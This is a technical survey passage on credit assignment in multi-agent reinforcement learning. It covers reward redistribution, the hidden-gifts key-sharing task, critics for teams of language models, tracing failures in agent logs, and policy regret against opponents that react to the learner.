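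In Kapoor and colleagues' formula, each agent receives the original reward plus its share, which could lead an agent to prefer a policy that is worse for the team. Suppose one policy earns the team 10 and gives agent 1 a 20% share, while another earns the team 8 and gives agent 1 a 60% share. Agent 1 receives 12 under the first policy and 12.8 under the second, so it prefers the second.

Splitting the reward over time alone avoids this problem, because each agent's total in every episode is still $R$. But even then, the proof assumes that rewards count equally whenever they arrive, while the experiments discounted them by 1% per step. With that discount, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 if it comes after 100 steps and 1 if redistribution moves it to the start.

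Kapoor and colleagues also argue that redistribution leaves the direction of each agent's policy update unchanged. Their derivation multiplies the reward in each episode by a factor between 0 and 1. A constant factor would only shorten the update, but this one varies between episodes, so some episodes count for more than others and the average direction can change. The main support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

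### How redistribution performed

Kapoor and colleagues ran tests on three battles in SMACLite, a lightweight version of a StarCraft benchmark, and three drills in Google Research Football, such as a counterattack. Both environments normally give rewards during an episode, but here the team received only the total reward at the end, after up to 100 steps. They trained every team with MAPPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change a policy and uses a critic with access to all agents' information.

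TAR² reached higher rewards than the earlier redistribution methods in all six tasks. Agents trained with the reward divided equally over all steps and agents stopped improving early. AREL, which mainly splits the reward over time, did badly in football, and its performance in the pass-and-shoot drill collapsed during training. STAS, which splits the reward over both time and agents, generally came closest to TAR². Kapoor and colleagues attribute part of the difference to AREL and STAS placing no limits on their predicted rewards, which can make training unstable. TAR² learned more slowly or less stably when they removed the rescaling, the information about the episode's ending or the action-prediction task.

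In football, teams trained with TAR² also matched or beat teams that received the environment's own rewards at every step. This is a stronger result than beating other ways of dividing a late reward, although hand-designed step rewards are not necessarily ideal for learning. The comparisons measure reward, not matches won.

Positive shares also cannot penalize an agent. One that makes a mistake in a winning episode still gets a small positive reward. If the final reward is 0, every agent gets 0 at every step, so the split doesn't show which step went wrong.

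### Hidden gifts

Redistributing a late reward requires a record that shows the important actions. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) introduces a task in which each agent benefits from something it cannot see the other do. The task is called the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for strangers to use.

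Two agents move around a four-by-four grid. Each has a locked door, and there is only one key. Each episode starts with the key, the doors and the agents at random positions. An agent can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it or open its door, and it sees only the nine squares around it. Opening its own door earns an agent 0.5. Once both doors are open, each agent receives another 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 150 steps.

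To earn the full reward, the first agent has to find the key, open its door and drop the key, and the second then has to find the key and open the other door. An agent that finds the key on the floor cannot tell whether the other agent left it as a gift or it has been there since the start.

The agent that gives up the key also has a credit problem. If the other agent goes on to use the key with probability $q$, dropping it after opening one's own door is worth $q \times 1$ on average. Early in training $q$ is small, so the benefit is hard to notice, while an agent that drops the key too soon can lose its own 0.5. As the other agent learns, $q$ changes, and so does the value of dropping the key.

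### Nine algorithms and a random policy

Malenfant and Richards gave every algorithm a memory of earlier observations and trained each one in ten separate runs of 10,000 episodes, with 32 copies of the environment in parallel:

- VDN, QMIX and QTRAN estimate a value for each agent's actions and combine them into one value for the team. MAVEN builds on this approach and adds coordinated exploration.
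- COMA uses a central critic with a counterfactual baseline.
- MAPPO shares networks between the agents, and IPPO trains a separate one for each.
- SAF lets agents exchange information through a shared memory.
- The plain policy-gradient method has a separate critic for each agent.

Every method opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Random agents sometimes drop the key by accident, and training removed those accidents. Agents trained with MAPPO, IPPO and SAF learned to open individual doors, so they earned more than random agents, but they rarely opened both. Agents trained with the four methods that combine values stopped dropping the key entirely. They either held on to it or avoided it, and earned little even from their own doors.

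One possible reason is that the agents did not know where they were in the sequence. Malenfant and Richards therefore gave four of the algorithms two extra signals showing whether the agent's own door was open and whether it held the key. All four still did worse than random. When Malenfant and Richards then gave each agent a record of its own last action, the plain policy-gradient agents did much better than random, but COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed.

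The last action matters because it lets an agent remember that it dropped the key and link this to a later reward. Lists of two or four past actions did worse than the last action alone, and lists of eight or sixteen did about as well. Shuffling the eight actions cut success almost to zero, so the useful information was in their order.

Further experiments with the successful policy-gradient agents changed other parts of the task:

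| Change | Effect on opening both doors |
|---|---|
| Bonus for dropping the key after opening one's own door | Success rose faster |
| Penalty for holding the key after opening one's own door | Agents tended to avoid the key |
| Reward for one's own door only | No success |
| Reward for both doors only | Some success, but much less |
| Random choice of which agent moves first | Almost no success |

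The last row suggests that the agents had settled into fixed roles. If the same agent always moves first, the two can learn which of them usually gets to the key. When the order varies, each agent is often wrong about what the other will do.

### Why shared values did worse

Malenfant and Richards suspect that sharing value estimates between agents obscured the useful signal. Suppose agent 1 opens its door while agent 2 happens to turn left, and the team's estimated value is the sum of the two agents' values. If that sum is too low, the update raises both agents' values, so turning left gets credit for a door it did not help open. Many updates contain this kind of error when one agent is earning rewards and the other is not. Agents that dropped the key before opening their own doors also earned nothing, which would have lowered the shared value estimate for dropping it.

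The comparison between COMA and the plain policy gradient supports this explanation. Both used the same kind of policy network and the same learning rate. They differed mainly in that COMA had a shared critic with a counterfactual baseline, while the plain method had separate critics. COMA also reused a larger store of past episodes. COMA agents sometimes dropped the key, but their training signal became unstable and then shrank towards zero.

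Other results do not fit so well. IPPO also failed, although its agents do not share networks. In a version with one agent, one key and one door, a learner that estimates the value of each action never got above 50% success, even after an extensive search for good settings. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN also estimate action values, so the long wait between picking up the key and opening the door may have caused part of their trouble. Malenfant and Richards do not know why the PPO-based methods failed, but they suggest that PPO's limit on the size of updates may work badly when the value of an action keeps changing.

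### A correction for the other agent's learning

Even with their last action, the policy-gradient agents varied a lot from run to run. Malenfant and Richards trace this to the shared reward. Once agent 1 has opened its door, whether it gets the shared reward depends on agent 2's policy, which changes with every update. They add a term to agent 1's policy gradient to account for this:

$$\frac{\nabla_1 \nabla_2\, J_c}{E[\log \pi_c]}$$

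Here $J_c$ is the agents' expected shared reward, and $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ measure how it changes as each agent adjusts its policy. The denominator is the average logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to the final action. Computing this term requires the other agent's policy. A second version, called self-correction, uses the agent's own policy instead, on the grounds that both agents receive the same reward and have the same best policy.

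In runs of 26,000 episodes, all the policy-gradient variants eventually reached fairly high success. Self-correction gave the steadiest results, and the full correction was somewhat steadier than no correction. A standard method of encouraging randomness in the policy did little to steady learning except early in training. Self-correction was steadier than two versions of LOLA, a method that anticipates how the other agent will learn. When only one of the two agents used self-correction, results were still steadier, but the agents succeeded later and less often.

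The experiments support the correction better than its derivation does. The derivation assumes that the episode succeeded and that the two agents' policies are statistically independent. In an earlier version of the work, Malenfant and Richards (2025) arrived at a different denominator. The correlation of 0.996 between the size of the self-correction term and the success rate is weak evidence, since the term is calculated from the shared reward and so grows with success. Reversing the sign of the term was a more informative test. The agents then competed for the key and stopped dropping it, so the term does influence cooperation. Self-correction also requires knowing in advance which part of the reward is shared, which the designer of this task knows but a learner elsewhere may not.

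A two-agent grid can show that a method can fail on a very small problem, and that one missing piece of information can account for much of the failure, but not how often such failures occur in larger tasks. The agents could not make explicit agreements, since even SAF's shared memory passes on only internal signals, whereas two people in the same position would probably agree to leave the key. Larger teams might do worse, because the wait between dropping the key and the shared reward grows with the number of doors. Settings may also matter, as the MAPPO agents here had a learning rate one-fiftieth that of Kapoor and colleagues' agents, although Malenfant and Richards did search for good settings for each method.

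### Training a team of language models on one score

Teams of language models face a similar problem with far longer records. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software-repair setup in which a single agent took about 64 turns and processed about 131,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per task. The usual feedback is a single verdict of success or failure. The survey covers work up to July 2026 and counts 56 methods whose main purpose is to assign credit within language-model training, of which only four were designed specifically for teams.

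The simplest approach is to credit the final score to every response that came before it. To reduce the noise, the trainer can sample $k$ alternative responses at each turn and continue the task from every one of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, calculate what this costs. With $N$ agents and $H$ turns, the number of responses the models must generate is

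$$\frac{N k\,(k^H - 1)}{k - 1}.$$

With two agents, four samples and five turns, the scheme needs 2,728 responses for a single task and reduces the variance of the estimate for the first turn by a factor of up to 1,024. With ten turns, it needs about 2.8 million responses.

A critic avoids this branching. It estimates the team's chance of success, $V$, from the conversation so far. The credit for a turn is the change in that estimate plus any reward received during the turn. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.4, rises to 0.7 after the first turn, and falls to 0.5 after the second. The third turn completes the task for a reward of 1, and the estimate drops to 0 because no further reward is possible. The credits are +0.3, -0.2 and +0.5, which add up to the final reward minus the starting estimate, 0.6. Like redistribution, this spreads one late reward over many steps, but a step can also receive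 negative credit.

Liu and colleagues compare a central critic, which reads all agents' conversations, with separate critics that each read only one. The critics are needed only during training, so the agents can work independently afterwards. In writing tasks, with few turns and frequent rewards, both approaches did about as well as training on final scores alone. In programming tasks with rare rewards and in longer Minecraft tasks, the central critic did best. Training on final scores needed many more samples, and the separate critics failed to converge. Each separate critic reads only part of what affects the result, while the other agents keep changing.

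The central critic in this method gives every agent the same credit for a turn, so if one agent writes good code and another breaks it, both receive the same signal. The method divides the reward across turns but relies on averaging over many runs to divide it among agents.

Agents with different jobs can also receive rewards on very different scales. According to Zhang, the Dr. MAS method measures each agent's results against that agent's own average instead of the team's. This kept training stable where the standard approach failed and raised average scores on math problems by 5.6 points.

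### Credit in words

A language model can also act as the critic and write its assessment in plain language. In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) leave the models' weights unchanged and improve the written instructions that each agent follows. After a set of attempts, the process has four steps:

1. A central critic reads the full record of each attempt and writes a separate assessment of how each agent helped or hurt the result.
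2. Another model turns each assessment into a suggested change to that agent's instructions.
3. A third call to a model merges the suggestions from several attempts and drops those that conflict or seem to reflect a one-off event.
4. A final call rewrites the instructions.

In Pistonball, for example, a row of pistons has to roll a ball to the left, and each piston sees only a narrow strip of the screen. The critic can identify the piston that blocked the ball and explain how it should move next time. A numerical score would show only that the piston did badly, not how to correct it.

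Yao and colleagues compared the method with seven others, including Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on its own failures, and TextGrad, which passes written feedback backward through a chain of model calls. The scores below are averages after five rounds of improvement.

| Task | LangMARL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several sources) | 60.2% | 59.1% (Reflexion) |
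| MATH (competition mathematics) | 56.0% | 53.8% (TextGrad) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 73.2% | 70.1% (Reflexion) |
| Overcooked, layout where agents must pass items | 148.9 | 138.5 (Reflexion) |
| Pistonball, 10 pistons | 37.2 | 33.5 (TextGrad) |
| Pistonball, 20 pistons | 22.9 | 14.3 (TextGrad) |

The gains on the three question-and-answer tasks are one to three points, which could partly be chance. The advantage is larger in the games, where agents have distinct positions and the critic has more differences to detect. Replacing the individual assessments with one shared signal lowered scores and made learning less stable, so the individual feedback seems to contribute. Yao and colleagues mainly used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both now very old, but the method also beat the best alternative with newer models in two Overcooked layouts.

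The method has trouble with long tasks, such as software projects with hundreds of steps. An early decision may affect the result only through a long chain of later ones, which the critic has to reconstruct from the text. More attempts did not always help larger teams, whose scores in Pistonball rose at first and then levelled off.

Others use a language model's judgement to train ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), a model compares pairs of situations from each agent's point of view, and these comparisons become frequent rewards for that agent. Agents trained this way learned faster and scored higher than those trained with hand-written individual rewards. Zhang also describes QLLM, in which a language model writes a short program that calculates each agent's credit. The program takes almost no compute to run, but any mistake in it affects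 every training example.

All these methods rely on the model's judgement about what caused the result. Zhang points out that a convincing explanation may still be wrong, and that the way to check it is to rerun the task with the step changed. The ablation by Yao and colleagues shows that individual assessments are more useful than a shared one, but it does not measure how many of the individual assessments were correct.

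### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Developers face the same problem when a team fails and they have to work out from a long log which agent made the mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

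Three methods used language models to identify both the agent and the step. One showed the model the whole log at once, another went through it step by step, and a third repeatedly narrowed the search to one half. The best result was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Showing the whole log worked better for finding the agent, while going step by step worked better for the step.

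Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* reported much better results for identifying the step that caused a failure. It prompts a model to infer the hidden cause of the failure, propose the smallest correction, and predict what would have happened next. The model found the right step in 47.5% of logs from automatically generated teams and 29.3% of logs from hand-built ones, compared with 16.7% and 12.1% for the baseline. Both sets of figures predate the models of 2026, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

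Finding the step at fault is harder than finding the agent at fault, partly because a log has more steps than agents. In a log with five agents and 50 steps, a random guess finds the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. Even after identifying the right agent, a model must choose among the ten or so steps that agent took. The first visible symptom also often appears long after the mistake. If a research agent copies a wrong figure in step 8 and the calculation fails in step 40, the log looks normal until then.

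Which step counts as decisive can also depend on the definition. Suppose a checking agent could have caught step 8's wrong figure at step 20 but missed it. Correcting either step would have saved the task. The benchmark's rule selects step 8 because it came first, although a developer might gain more from improving the checker. If the team made two unrelated mistakes and each was enough to ruin the task, correcting only one would not help, so no single step is decisive. Difference rewards have the same problem when either of two agents could have put out a fire alone, because removing one agent would not change the outcome.

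### What a log cannot show

Some failures cannot be traced from the log, however capable the reader is. If a team's log omits something that influenced an agent's choice, such as the state of a website or database, it can fit two opposite explanations, as the record in the opening example did. Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from such a log even whether a step helped or hurt.

Rerunning the task can show which step caused a failure, if the developer can restore the situation before that step. The developer can restart the task from different points in the log and measure how often the team succeeds. If it succeeds 80% of the time when restarted before step 8 and 10% of the time when restarted after it, step 8 caused the drop. Checking each of 64 steps with 20 restarts would take 1,280 runs. Repeatedly halving the part of the log being searched takes only about 120 runs, but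 it works only if the chance of success drops once and does not recover. With 20 restarts, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 11 percentage points, so the search can find large mistakes but not small ones.

Restarting from the text alone may not restore the original situation. A website may have changed, a tool may return a different answer, and the model's internal state may differ slightly even when the text is the same. Zhang recommends running the same restart several times without changing anything, to see how much the results vary. A developer can blame a step only if changing it makes a larger difference than that variation.

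## Opponents that react to what the learner did before

External regret compares the learner's performance with that of the best fixed action against the moves the other agents actually made. If those agents were reacting to the learner, they might have moved differently had it played that action throughout, so the comparison can misjudge how well the action would have done.

Case A of the opening example, in which agent 2 copies agent 1's previous choice, shows how misleading the result can be. Crediting each part of the reward to the round of the choice that caused it gives agent 1 a reward of

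$$r_t = x_t - 2y_t = x_t - 2x_{t-1}.$$

The totals are the same as before, apart from the first and last rounds.

If agent 1 always chooses 0, so does agent 2, and agent 1 earns nothing. Always choosing 1 against those recorded 0s would have earned a point per round, so agent 1's external regret is about $T$. But agent 2 would have copied the 1s, and agent 1 would have lost a point per round. If agent 1 always chooses 1, it loses a point per round, but its external regret is 0 because choosing 0 against agent 2's recorded 1s would have earned -2 per round.

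| Agent 1's play | Reward per round | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | $T$ | 0 |
| Always 1 | -1 | 0 | $T$ |
| Coin toss | $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}T$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}T$ |

Policy regret, in the last column, compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned by playing one action from the start, including the other agents' reactions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define it by letting the reward in round $t$ depend on everything the learner has done so far, which they write as $r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$. External regret changes only the last entry:

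$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, a) - \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

Policy regret changes the whole history:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a, \dots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

The two are equal if no opponent reacts to what the learner did before. Arora and colleagues point out that when opponents do react, a learner can lower its external regret without earning more, by provoking replies against which the other actions would do badly. Always choosing 1 in case A does this.

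### Opponents with long and short memories

This literature calls whatever sets the learner's rewards an opponent or adversary, even if it is not hostile. If the opponent can remember the whole history of play, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. Suppose there are ten actions, and the opponent works out which one the learner is most likely to play first. If the learner does play it first, every action gives reward 0 from then on. Otherwise every action gives reward 1. The learner plays that action first with probability at least 1/10, so its expected policy regret is at least about $T/10$. Its external regret is 0, because all actions give the same reward as each other after the first round.

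An opponent can also exploit a particular learning method throughout the game. EXP3, a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards, keeps a probability of choosing each action. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that runs its own copy of EXP3 and assigns larger losses to the actions EXP3 is more likely to choose. EXP3 ends up choosing all actions equally often. With ten actions, it loses about 0.1 per round, whereas a learner that repeated any single action would see its loss per round shrink towards zero.

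Low policy regret becomes possible if the opponent remembers only the learner's last $m$ actions. The learner can then use the block method that worked for unlabelled rewards, holding each action for $b$ rounds, with $b$ larger than $m$, and passing each block's average to an ordinary bandit algorithm. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action. From then on it pays what it would have paid had the learner always played that action. The first $m$ rounds of each block can cost up to $m$ points. There are $T/b$ blocks, so policy regret is at most of order

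$$\sqrt{KTb} + \frac{mT}{b}.$$

Long blocks give the algorithm few measurements, which raises the first term, and short blocks mean many switches, which raises the second. Blocks whose length grows like $T^{1/3}$ balance the two terms and give a total of order $T^{2/3}$. With ten actions, a million rounds and $m = 1$, the best block length is about 74 rounds and the bound is about 41,000, compared with 3,162 when the opponent does not react.

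When rewards were unlabelled but the opponent did not react, switching actions only blurred the learner's measurements, so each block of repeated actions only had to be longer than the delay. An opponent that reacts can withhold reward after every switch, so the learner has to switch less often as the game gets longer.

### Why $T^{2/3}$ is the limit

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that when each change of action adds one point to the learner's loss, no learner can improve on regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ by more than logarithmic factors. The opponent needs to remember only the previous round to impose this penalty.

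In one construction, all actions but one give the same reward, which drifts randomly over time. The remaining action always gives $\varepsilon$ more. A learner that repeats one action cannot tell whether its reward includes the extra $\varepsilon$, so it has to switch actions and look for a jump. The jump is small compared with the noise, so the learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ switches to detect it. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and each switch loses one point, the learner loses about 10,000 points by switching. Over a million rounds, a learner that never finds the best action loses up to $0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000$ points, which is also 10,000.

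It is hard to make the amount wander without leaving the range from 0 to 1. An ordinary random walk drifts out of that range unless its steps are too small to hide $\varepsilon$. Independent draws stay within it, but the learner could then average many rounds of each action and find the best with very few switches. As a compromise, Dekel and colleagues set each round's amount to that of a chosen earlier round plus fresh noise. The earlier round's number is the current round's number with the last 1 in its binary form changed to 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. Over a million rounds, each amount then contains at most 20 pieces of noise, and each switch gives the learner at most 20 useful comparisons.

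They also prove that if an algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in the ordinary problem, an opponent can force it to make a number of switches almost proportional to $T$. Such an algorithm could therefore do very badly against an opponent that reacts to switches.

If the learner sees the reward every action would have given in each round, regret with switching costs falls back to order $\sqrt{T}$, because the learner can find the best action without trying the others. But *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that a more general opponent with a short memory can still force regret of order $T^{2/3}$ on this learner. This is because the learner sees the reward each action would give after its actual history, but not the reward that action would give after being played for several rounds.

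### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret, or vice versa. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* by describing an opponent against which any play with low regret of one kind has regret of the other kind that grows in proportion to $T$.

One such opponent sets the reward for each action based on the learner's previous two actions. If those two were the same, repeating the action earns ½ and switching earns 1. If they differed, every action earns 0. A learner that always plays A earns ½ per round and has no policy regret. Its external regret is $T/2$, because B would have earned 1 in every round. A learner that alternates between A and B earns nothing. No other action would have earned anything in those rounds either, so its external regret is 0, but its policy regret is $T/2$.

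In this example, a learner can still avoid both kinds of regret by repeating the pattern A, A, B, B, which earns 1 and 0 in turn and so averages ½. Reducing the reward for a change from 1 to 0.9 prevents this. Each change then earns at most 0.9 over two rounds in which staying would have earned 1, so a learner with low policy regret must change only rarely. With two actions, its external regret is then at least about $0.2T$.

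The conflict disappears if both players in a repeated game use stable learning methods with low external regret. A method is stable if changing the other player's last few moves would barely change its action probabilities. EXP3 is stable, and changing the last $m$ moves before each round shifts its probabilities by a total of order $m\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. A player who faces such a method has policy regret of at most its own external regret plus a term of about that size.

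This guarantee is narrower than its name suggests, because the theorem's comparison replaces only the player's last $m$ moves. The comparison includes the opponent's immediate reactions but not the gradual change that hundreds of consistent moves would cause. A player can therefore have low regret by this measure and still miss the gains from steering a slow learner, which trained agents can learn to do. The theorem does not apply to agent 2 in case A, because changing one move by agent 1 completely changes agent 2's next move.

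### Four kinds of opponent in a Markov game

In a Markov game, the learner chooses a whole policy for each episode, and the opponent can reply to that policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies what the learner must assume about these replies to achieve low policy regret. In the following bounds, $T$ is the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each, $S$ the number of states and $K$ the number of the learner's actions.

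| Opponent | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | At least of order $T$ |
| Short memory, rule may change between episodes | At least of order $\sqrt{T(SK/L)^L}$ for an opponent with $L$ policies |
| Short memory, fixed rule | At least of order $\min(T, K^{HS})$ |
| Short memory, fixed rule, similar replies to similar policies | At most of order $\sqrt{T}$, times factors polynomial in $H$, $S$ and $K$ |

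The short-memory assumption rules out the same trap as in the bandit problem. Without it, the opponent could treat the learner badly forever because of the policy the learner used in the first episode.

An opponent with a short memory can still be hard to learn against if its rule can change. The second bound applies even to an opponent that ignores the learner and switches among $L$ policies in an arbitrary order. To the learner, such an opponent is like an environment that secretly switches among $L$ versions at the start of each episode. With $SK = 100$ and $L = 10$, the factor $(SK/L)^L$ is $10^{10}$, so the learner needs more than ten billion episodes before its average regret becomes small.

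A fixed rule prevents this switching, but the opponent can still make the best policy as hard to find as a password. Suppose it plays a move that gives the learner 1 in reply to one policy and a move that gives the learner 0 in reply to every other. Failed policies give no hint about which one succeeds, so the learner may have to try them all. With 2 actions, 10 states and 10 steps, there are $2^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{30}$. Learning the opponent's policy after each episode does not help, because its reply to one policy gives no information about its reply to another.

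Under the last assumption, which Nguyen-Tang and Arora call consistency, if two of the learner's policies choose the same action in a given state and step, the opponent must play the same way there against both. The learner then has to learn only one reply for each combination of step, state and action, which in the example means 200 replies instead of $10^{30}$.

Real opponents may not be consistent. Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent would be, because it gains nothing from arbitrary replies. But an opponent that plans ahead can have good reason to be inconsistent. If its first move determines the next state, its best first move depends on what the learner will do in that state, so two learner policies that agree at step 1 can have different best replies at that step. The guarantee still holds under small inconsistencies, with extra regret proportional to their size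 and to $T$.

When the opponent replies only to the current policy, the learner uses its records to estimate the game and the opponent's replies. It then plays the policy that would do best under the most favourable estimates that fit the data. It can change policy freely because earlier policies don't affect the replies. If the opponent remembers the last $m$ policies, its replies in the first $m-1$ episodes after a change depend on both old and new policies. The learner therefore records nothing during those episodes and then keeps the new policy for a long run.

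Policy regret still grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, although a short-memory opponent can force $T^{2/3}$ in bandits. The slower growth is possible because the opponent's rule is now assumed to be fixed, so old data stays valid. The wandering rewards of Dekel and colleagues would violate this assumption. However, the bound for longer memories is larger if some situations are rare. If the rarest possible situation has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the main term grows by a factor of 100, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora do not know whether this increase is avoidable. Both algorithms must also search the learner's whole set of policies, which is impractical in all but tiny games.

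### Seeing only part of the game

In many games the learner sees only signals about the state, as a driver sees other cars but not where they are going. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt{T}$ result to this setting. The opponent still follows a fixed rule with a short memory. A smoothness condition replaces consistency, and requires the opponent to respond similarly to policies that look similar to it. This also rules out the password opponent. The result also requires that a few consecutive observations be enough to tell different versions of the game apart.

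The learner plays one policy per phase, and each phase may last up to twice as long as the one before. It first repeats the policy for $m-1$ episodes to let the opponent settle into its reply, and discards the results. Then it collects data, and after every episode it checks whether another model fits much better than the one behind its choice. If so, it ends the phase early. The learner picks policies that look good under optimistic guesses, so without this check it could follow one bad guess for a number of episodes proportional to $T$.

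Arora also proves that regret must grow at least like $\sqrt{T}$, even if the learner sees the state and the opponent never reacts. Under these assumptions, reactions therefore do not change the order of regret, but they can make the constants very large. For example, with ten possible observations for each player and a window of three steps, one factor in the measure of the game's complexity is a million.

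The opponent's memory may also fade gradually instead of stopping after $m$ episodes. If the opponent keeps a running summary of the learner's policies in which the weight on each past policy falls by 10% per episode, the learner needs about 145 warm-up episodes per phase in a game of a million episodes. If the weight halves each episode, the learner needs about 30.

### Opponents that remember through their own moves

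So far, policy regret has compared the learner with a fixed action or policy, but good play in a repeated game may mean responding to the opponent's moves. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar et al., 2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player 0. If both players keep their external regret low, they end up defecting. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, they each earn 0.6 per round. Yet each has external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting against the other's recorded cooperation would have earned 1.

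Liu and colleagues therefore compare the learner with strategies that can respond to the history and change over time, and they account for how the opponent would respond to those strategies. By this measure, which they call repeated policy regret, a player in mutual tit-for-tat has total regret of at most 0.4, which it could gain only by defecting in the last round.

Low regret against such a strong comparison is impossible without restrictions. Suppose the learner guesses which side of a coin is up, and the opponent sets the coin each round to the side the learner is less likely to guess. The learner is wrong at least half the time, while a strategy that can change every round could be right every time. The comparison strategies must therefore change slowly. They also must not have perfect memory, because a fixed strategy could then use the length of the history to tell which round it is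 and choose its guess separately for each round.

The opponent's memory must also be restricted, and limiting it to the last round is not enough. Liu and colleagues construct an opponent that opens with one of two signals. In round 2 it copies the learner's first move after one signal and does the opposite after the other. From round 3 on it repeats its own previous move. It remembers only one round, yet the learner's first move decides whether it cooperates or defects for the rest of the game. The learner has to make that move before seeing the signal, so the opponent can choose a signal that leads to permanent defection with probability at least 1/2. Regret then grows in proportion to $T$.

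In effect, the opponent uses its own moves to store information about the past. The block method for bandits does not face this problem because rewards in that setting depend only on the learner's last $m$ actions. The bandit results' short-memory assumption is therefore more restrictive than it sounds when the opponent is another player in a game.

One solution requires the influence of older rounds to fade exponentially. The simplest algorithm by Liu and colleagues needs the influence of history to be very weak. With two players, nothing in the history may raise the probability of one of an opponent's two moves from 50% to more than about 56%. Tit-for-tat far exceeds this limit. Another of their algorithms allows strong reactions to a fixed number of past rounds, provided that every player sometimes acts at random and the opponent's strategy changes slowly. An opponent that copies the learner's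 last move nine times out of ten and otherwise tosses a coin would qualify. However, the learner must see the opponent's full strategy after each round, including what it would have done after other histories, and few real opponents reveal this.

One test of the simpler approach used the stag hunt, where two players earn 1 each by hunting a stag together and 0.5 each by both hunting hares. A player who hunts a stag alone earns only 0.1. Over 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, players that took reactions into account hunted the stag together more often than players that did not. This supports the idea that a measure that includes reactions can favour cooperation, but the game was very small and both players used the same method.

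### Unlabelled late rewards from an opponent that reacts

*Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback* (2022) combines delayed feedback with an opponent that sets rewards in response to the learner's last $m$ actions. Each reward arrives in unlabelled instalments over up to $d$ rounds after the choice, and the opponent can decide how to split it in response to everything the learner has done.

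Low external regret is impossible against these opponents, even when the delay and the opponent's memory are both one round. *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback* proves this with two actions, one of which is good, but the learner isn't told which. In odd rounds, the good action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the reward arrives one round late. In the next round, both actions give 0 if the learner just chose the good action and 1 otherwise, and this reward arrives immediately.

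| Choice in odd round | Its reward, paid late | Reward of the next round | Learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 1 | 0 | 0, then 1 |
| Other action | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 |

The learner always sees 0, 1, 0, 1, so it can never find out which action is good. It picks the wrong one in half of the odd rounds on average, so its external regret is $T/4$. A learner can keep external regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ if it faces only one of these difficulties, either an opponent that reacts or rewards that come late and unlabelled.

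However, the learner in this example has a policy regret of 0, because every sequence of choices earns exactly 1 point per two rounds. The external regret of $T/4$ comes entirely from comparing the learner with an agent that collects the good action's reward without facing the opponent's reaction.

Low policy regret is achievable with the same block method, except that the learner caps each block's average at 1. Three errors occur around each switch. Some of the previous action's rewards arrive during the new block, some of the current action's rewards arrive after it ends, and for $m$ rounds the opponent is still reacting to earlier choices. Together they add at most about $2d + m$ points per block, so policy regret is at most of order

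$$\sqrt{KTb} + \frac{(2d+m)T}{b}.$$

Blocks that grow like $T^{1/3}$ again give regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The learner can choose this length without knowing $d$ or $m$, but the guarantee holds only once the blocks are longer than both. With ten actions and a delay of 100, the blocks become long enough after about ten million rounds. A learner that knows the delay can start with longer blocks. Over a million rounds with $m = 1$, blocks of 2,500 rounds give a regret bound of about 239,000 points out of a possible million, compared with about 32,000 when the opponent doesn't react.

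The earlier method for unlabelled rewards could use short blocks because it randomised their length. Randomising the length does not help against an opponent that watches the learner, because the opponent can see when the action changes and time the instalments accordingly. Short blocks also make the number of switches proportional to $T$, and each switch can now reduce the learner's reward.

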